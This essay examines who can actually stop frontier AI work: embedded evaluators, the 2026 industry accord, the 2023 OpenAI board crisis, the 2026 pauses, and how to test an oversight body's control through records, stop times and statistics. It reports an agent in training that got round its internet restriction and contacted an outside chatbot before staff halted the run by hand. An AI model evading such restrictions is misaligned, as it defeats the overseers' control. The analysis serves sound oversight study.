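In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

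Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. METR's staff may see as much as those examiners do, but the examiners work for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR can only publish what it finds. Publishing gives it some influence over customers, employees and legislators, but less if a report comes out months after the launch. Either company could also decline to renew its agreement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the principles that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed for legislation.

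The American government has asked for similar measures without requiring them. In September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The government's AI task force sounded tougher when it began work in October. It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

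The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies that had signed it agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

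By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review its compliance.

The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and it sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Its deadlines may matter most at companies that did not already have a safety team or a board committee of this kind. But none of the commitments gives anyone the right to stop a model. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the auditor depends on the company it audits, much as Boeing's certification staff depend on Boeing.

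Three of the companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also plan to found a body to set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 and that it will have no government oversight.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Few oversight bodies have had a stronger formal right to do so. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the business, it owed its duty to that non-profit's mission rather than to investors, and no shareholder could outvote it.

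The board's dismissal of Altman lasted four days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If they had all left, the board would still have had the right to run OpenAI, but with less than a tenth of the staff. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had formal authority over the company, but the employees and Microsoft had the real authority because OpenAI could not operate without them.

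The directors may have had reasons other than safety for dismissing Altman, so this may not be a case of safety losing to money. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened, but that an independent review put the dismissal down to the directors' loss of trust in Altman and not to worries about safety. The review reported to directors who had joined after the crisis. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, trust and safety are hard to separate, since a board cannot oversee safety if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it.

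Dismissing the chief executive is also a clumsy way to stop a model, because a board that must risk the whole company to object to a launch will accept nearly every one. The committee's right under the 2025 memorandum is much narrower, so using it should put less at risk. But employees and investors could put the same kind of pressure on a committee that blocked a product they were counting on.

### Who stopped work in 2026?

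OpenAI and Anthropic made at least four notable decisions to pause, delay or cancel something in the second half of 2026.

| Decision | Trigger | What it held up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (announced in August) | A security incident, and signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks of training on its latest models, and its largest planned run for longer |
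| OpenAI pauses its most advanced work (20 September to 1 October) | An incident with a research model | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in safety tests | A release planned for October |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | No incident: it had raised its own standards | The start of the main training, by at least six weeks |

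OpenAI described the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work. It uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee. Either may have pressed for the pause in private, but outsiders cannot tell.

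One of OpenAI's existing rules seemed to apply. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI decided that a model called Astra might have reached that level. It paused much of the work on Astra but continued the parts that met stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to a model, and described stronger safeguards. The rule evidently had some effect. But within those 25 days the company decided when the rule applied and wrote the standard for lifting it, and the framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

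OpenAI has also given some of its staff a right to stop work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the safety, security and research teams receive an alert when the monitoring system detects something worrying. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. Unlike the shuttle engineers, they don't have to prove the danger. However, the research team has an incentive to conclude that an alarm is false, and managers can presumably restart the work, so the right's effect depends heavily on whether the teams use it when a pause is expensive. In one OpenAI incident in 2026, hours passed between the alert and the manual stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* now reports 35 seconds from decision to halt.

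The second pause lasted eleven days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes changes that followed, including a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof on the people who want to train the model. OpenAI acknowledged that a rigorous safety case was still an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

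The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a case of safety reviewers stopping a release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cites OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. In April 2025, OpenAI had launched an update to GPT-4o even though some testers felt it was slightly off. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the reviewers had measurements and a standard to compare them with. It is unclear whether Jain could have blocked the release if Altman had wanted it. The commercial cost may have been modest, since OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

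In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late November, it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

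Anthropic announced these decisions less than two weeks after selling shares for the first time, so it was evidently willing to disappoint new investors. But the essay's passage about the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), attributes the decision only to "we", which could mean the executives, the board or both.

As far as the public record shows, the executives of both companies agreed with every one of these stops and may have initiated them all. Their willingness to stop despite the disadvantages to their companies is encouraging. However, these cases don't show whether OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust could have stopped the work if the executives had wanted to continue.

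### How much is a voluntary pause worth?

Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. He has called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would miss great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI and Anthropic both prefer to talk about "pacing" development. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

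Executives can see test results before outside bodies do, and they can stop a training run the same day without persuading a court or a regulator. A company can also pause voluntarily on weaker evidence than a law would require. Anthropic, for example, delayed its model although no incident had occurred.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think the delay will achieve very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls it a step in the right direction, but the group estimates from its model that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay can be costly for the company that makes it, as Amodei claims, and still barely slow the field, because the six weeks apply only to that company's next model. Its smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors carry on as before.

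Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is therefore about how hard the technical problem is. If a year or two of careful work could make advanced AI safe, delays at the American companies might be enough. If it takes a decade, a company or country acting alone will fall behind long before it has solved the problem.

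Other critics are more concerned about who makes the decision. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes several researchers on the shelved model. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considered slowing down irrelevant and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

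The comparison with cars is fair for the release of a model, but regulators know how to test a car's brakes and are less able to test a frontier model. A government office that had to judge one would depend heavily on the company that built it, as the FAA depended on Boeing for its knowledge of the 737 MAX. The office might approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one because it did not understand the technology. Evaluators who work inside the companies could reduce this dependence if they were free to tell the regulator what they saw.

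Competition discourages executives from stopping even when they see a danger themselves. Suppose two equally advanced companies would each accept a six-week delay if the other did the same. A company that delays alone falls six weeks behind, so both may carry on even though each would prefer that both wait. A rule binding both companies would solve this problem if somebody could check that they followed it. Anthropic blamed its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, so its response to such a rule would show how much of its reluctance to pause came from competition.

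## How can one tell whether an oversight body has control?

Outsiders know that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, but not whether anyone could have stopped it against the executives' wishes. Company directors and regulators have the same difficulty with most oversight bodies. An organisation chart shows that a review board exists and its minutes show that it met, but control depends on what would happen if the board opposed something its superiors badly wanted.

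### Woods's four criteria

After the loss of *Columbia*, NASA planned to reform its safety office, and congressional staff asked the researcher David Woods how to design such an office. He admits in *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) that the question caught him off guard. His answer was that the office should be:

- *independent*: it can challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk, and has its own funding and leaders chosen outside the normal chain of command;
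- *involved*: it takes part in everyday decisions, for instance by owning technical standards, granting waivers and helping to define what counts as an anomaly;
- *informed*: it actively finds out how people do the work, which may differ from how managers imagine it;
- *informative*: it uses what it learns to show the organisation where to change or spend money.

Woods points out that these criteria conflict. An oversight office that stays out of planning can question a launch freely but hears little about it, and even a position in senior management can cut the office off from the work. If it joins every planning meeting, it hears a great deal but may come to share the planners' assumptions.

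He also describes a trap he calls "cold water and an empty gun". A safety office raises questions that hold up a project but has nothing to offer when the project's managers ask for help in fixing the problem, so they start to leave the office out. He would therefore give the office money to spend on solutions, such as training people to respond to anomalies. He argues that safety spending matters most when an organisation can least afford it, which is a good reason to settle the office's budget before the pressure starts.

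The four criteria come from Woods's reasoning about accidents and other research, and he did not test whether offices that meet them prevent more accidents. The criteria fit the recommendations of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board well, but he had advised the Board, so the agreement is not independent support.

### Lines of defence and internal audit

Many companies, especially in finance, deal with the conflict between independence and involvement by giving the two jobs to different people. This scheme is called the *three lines of defence*. The first line is the managers who make and sell the product and manage its risks. The second is the risk and compliance staff who help and challenge them. The third is *internal audit*, a department that reports to the board of directors and checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. Schuett (2022) proposed the scheme for AI companies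 in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*.

Schuett's later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), concentrates on the third line, internal audit. A chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that report. Directors need this second opinion because most work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. At an AI developer, the auditors could check whether the company keeps its promises to pause. A pause is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. The auditors would therefore attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. They could also hear from employees who are afraid to tell their managers about a danger.

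Schuett reports several objections to the three lines. The second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it, and it may lack the skill to challenge what it sees. People may also relax because somebody else is checking, as some bank managers apparently did when their banks appointed risk officers. Schuett accepts that internal audit can delay decisions, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence it, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. He also wants outside auditors and, eventually, regulation.

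Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines reduce risk. The closest he cites is a survey of the heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk, but an audit can reassure managers without reducing risk. Schuett thinks randomised trials of such arrangements are not feasible. That seems too pessimistic for internal audit, since a company that can audit only 20 of its 40 units each year could choose them at random and later compare incidents in the audited and unaudited units.

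Auditors also have to decide what to examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance, which includes release decisions and overrides. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but they can become disconnected from the technology. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident-handling policies in 2017, but attackers still broke into its systems through known weaknesses that nobody had patched.

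Annual audits can also be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a developer might release three between audits. They suggest adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks after events such as a release that went ahead without a required signature. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers who sign are already expected to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board, but they can choose who does the checking.

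### Six questions for the records

Suppose a new outside director joins the invented bank, and the head of payments assures her that the review board can veto software releases. She can't observe the board's independence directly, so she asks six questions and looks up the answers herself in documents she requests.

| Question | Where she looks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Who can override the board? | The board's terms of reference and the deployment tool's list of approvers | The head of payments |
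| Who must sign an override? | The file of signed overrides | Nobody, and there is no file |
| Who pays the reviewers? | Budgets and appraisals | A manager who reports to the head of payments |
| What can the reviewers see without asking? | Their access permissions and login history | Release forms, but no test results |
| What happens if the board says nothing? | The deployment tool's settings | The release goes ahead after two days |
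| When did someone last try the stop? | The record of the last drill | Fourteen months ago, on a test system |

The board is therefore still at the second level of power, where a body is only consulted, even if people at the bank say it has a veto.

The head of payments could still override objections if she needed the chief executive's signature each time. But she would have to defend each override to someone with a different deadline, and the chief executive could not later claim that he had never heard the objection. The managers who approved the *Challenger* launch could truthfully say that they had not heard the objections to it.

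An empty override file can mean that nobody overrode the board or that nobody recorded the overrides. To find out, the director can compare the deployment tool's log with the board's minutes. If the log lists 430 releases and the minutes list 391, 39 never reached the board. This check is hard to evade because the tool records every release automatically.

The fourth question is what reviewers can see *without asking*, because a request warns the other side and lets it refuse or choose what to send. Gomez and colleagues describe a limited review of this kind at Anthropic, where in 2025 the outside evaluator METR reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. Reviewers' login history also matters, because a reviewer who has not opened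 the test results all year learns nothing from having access.

The default matters most when the board is busy. Suppose 40 releases arrive each week and the board has time to read 25. If releases go out unless the board objects, the other 15 go out unread. If they need the board's approval, those 15 wait, which gives the head of payments a reason to want more reviewers but also a reason to abolish the rule. OpenAI chose the stricter default for Control Room, its system for stopping models in its research clusters. If Control Room itself goes down, the models stop producing output.

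Anyone testing whether an oversight body can stop a system has to check that the software itself stopped. A message on the screen may show only that the command was sent, as the valve's indicator light did at Three Mile Island.

Bad answers to the six questions are more informative than good ones. If the deployment tool releases software without the board's approval, the board can't block a release. But a reviewer with every formal protection may still be afraid to object, as some of Boeing's certification staff were. The director should also talk to the reviewers without their managers in the room.

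### Where the time goes in a stop

Suppose a new version of the bank's software starts charging customers twice, making 200 double payments a minute. After 15 minutes an alarm reaches the engineer on duty. She rings her manager, who wants to be sure the fault is real. They spend a while trying to reach the head of payments, and then the three of them argue about whether a shutdown would do more harm than the fault. Two hours after the alarm they decide to shut the software down, which takes another ten minutes.

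The bank could buy a faster switch. Or it could agree in advance that the engineer on duty will stop the software, without asking anyone, if the monitoring system counts more than 50 double payments in five minutes. She would then need perhaps five minutes to confirm the count.

| | Detection | Decision | Execution | Stop time | Double payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 15 min | 120 min | 10 min | 145 min | 29,000 |
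| With a one-minute switch | 15 min | 120 min | 1 min | 136 min | 27,200 |
| With an agreed trigger | 15 min | 5 min | 10 min | 30 min | 6,000 |

Even an instant switch would save only ten minutes, while the trigger saves 115. The managers still argue about whether to stop, but they do so in advance, before anyone knows which launch the trigger will interrupt.

If an agreed trigger wrongly stops the software five times a year for half an hour each time, customers lose two and a half hours of service. The trigger also covers only the faults that somebody thought of. For other faults, the bank needs a general rule about what to do while people are still unsure, like the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026 for its research. OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. The two 30-minute periods and Control Room's 35-second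 limit would add up to a stop time of about an hour.

A real incident the following month took much longer. On 20 September an AI agent in training at OpenAI got round a restriction on its internet access. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message to an outside chatbot, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection took about 7 per cent of the time between that first message and the end of the run. The published times don't show how much of the rest staff spent deciding and how much they spent carrying out the decision.

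OpenAI announced Control Room after this incident. Its 35 seconds are counted from when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the work, so the figure covers only execution. A director should ask for all three times, preferably measured in an unannounced drill. California may soon ask for something similar. According to Stan, its governor ordered officials in September to work towards a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular tests.

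### How little a clean record proves

The head of payments also points out that the board has made four objections since she promised last spring to respect them, and that she has accepted all four.

If a manager accepts each objection with probability p, the chance that she accepts four in a row is p⁴, which is about 5 per cent when p = 0.47. By the usual 95 per cent standard, four acceptances in a row therefore rule out only acceptance rates below about 47 per cent. A manager who ignored half of all objections would still accept four in a row about one time in sixteen. Ruling out rates below 90 per cent would take 29 acceptances in a row, or more than seven years at four objections a year.

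Even this calculation can overstate the board's control, because it counts all objections equally. The board may have raised only the objections it expected to win, or all four may have delayed a minor release by a day. The director should therefore ask what the organisation lost through each delay.

A board that never objects is even harder to judge. It may defer to the head of payments, or it may be so effective that teams fix or withdraw bad releases before the meeting. The director can look at early drafts to see how many releases changed after a reviewer commented. She can also have someone send the board five invented releases with serious faults, then withdraw them before deployment. If the board misses all five, its true detection rate is probably below 45 per cent. If it catches all five, its silence about real releases is more reassuring.

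A record with few incidents has similar problems, because the number recorded depends on what happens to the people who report them. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* gives an example from aviation. When the FAA promised not to prosecute pilots who reported near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. After it withdrew the promise, reports fell sixfold, to about half the original number, probably without a matching improvement in safety.

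### What accident inquiries can't show

Much of the detailed evidence on weak oversight comes from disaster inquiries, which examine only organisations where something went badly wrong. Suppose 80 per cent of all organisations had weak oversight bodies, and this made no difference to their safety. Inquiries would still find weak oversight in about 80 per cent of the accidents they examined, and readers would naturally blame it. An inquiry can trace how one objection failed, but it can't show how often weak oversight did no harm.

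Studies of successful organisations have the opposite bias. The Berkeley researchers chose aircraft carriers because the carriers had few serious accidents, but other organisations may have used the same practices and failed. Research on workers who stop unsafe jobs partly avoids both biases because it covers ordinary days, but it seldom covers decisions that could lead to a disaster.

Investigators also know the outcome. Woods writes that early signs of danger are always uncertain and open to other interpretations, and look strong and clear only after a failure. He compares good safety staff to skilled weather forecasters, who start each day by looking for the unsettled part of the picture and follow up small discrepancies, most of which turn out not to matter. A good safety office will also raise many worries that come to nothing. After an accident, investigators focus on the one that mattered,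 and the managers who dismissed it look more foolish than they may have been.

A fairer comparison would match each project that had an accident with several similar projects that had none. Researchers would collect the documents written before the outcome and remove anything that revealed it. Assessors would then answer the six questions for every project without knowing which ones had accidents. If weak answers were more common among the projects that had accidents, that would be evidence that oversight matters, though careful organisations might also be safer for other reasons.

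Following organisations forward in time would be more convincing but would require a great deal of data. If strong oversight cut the risk of a serious accident from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 combined years of experience from each group of organisations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It therefore helps to study outcomes that vary every year, such as the share prices used in the research on banks' risk functions.

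A single company can learn something much sooner from its own overrides. Suppose the bank's board opposed 50 releases that went ahead anyway, and six of them (12 per cent) failed, while 20 of the 1,000 releases it approved (2 per cent) failed. The board can evidently recognise a risky release. It may be even better at this than the comparison shows, because managers probably override the objections that seem weakest. To make the comparison, the bank has to record every override, including the 44 that did no harm.
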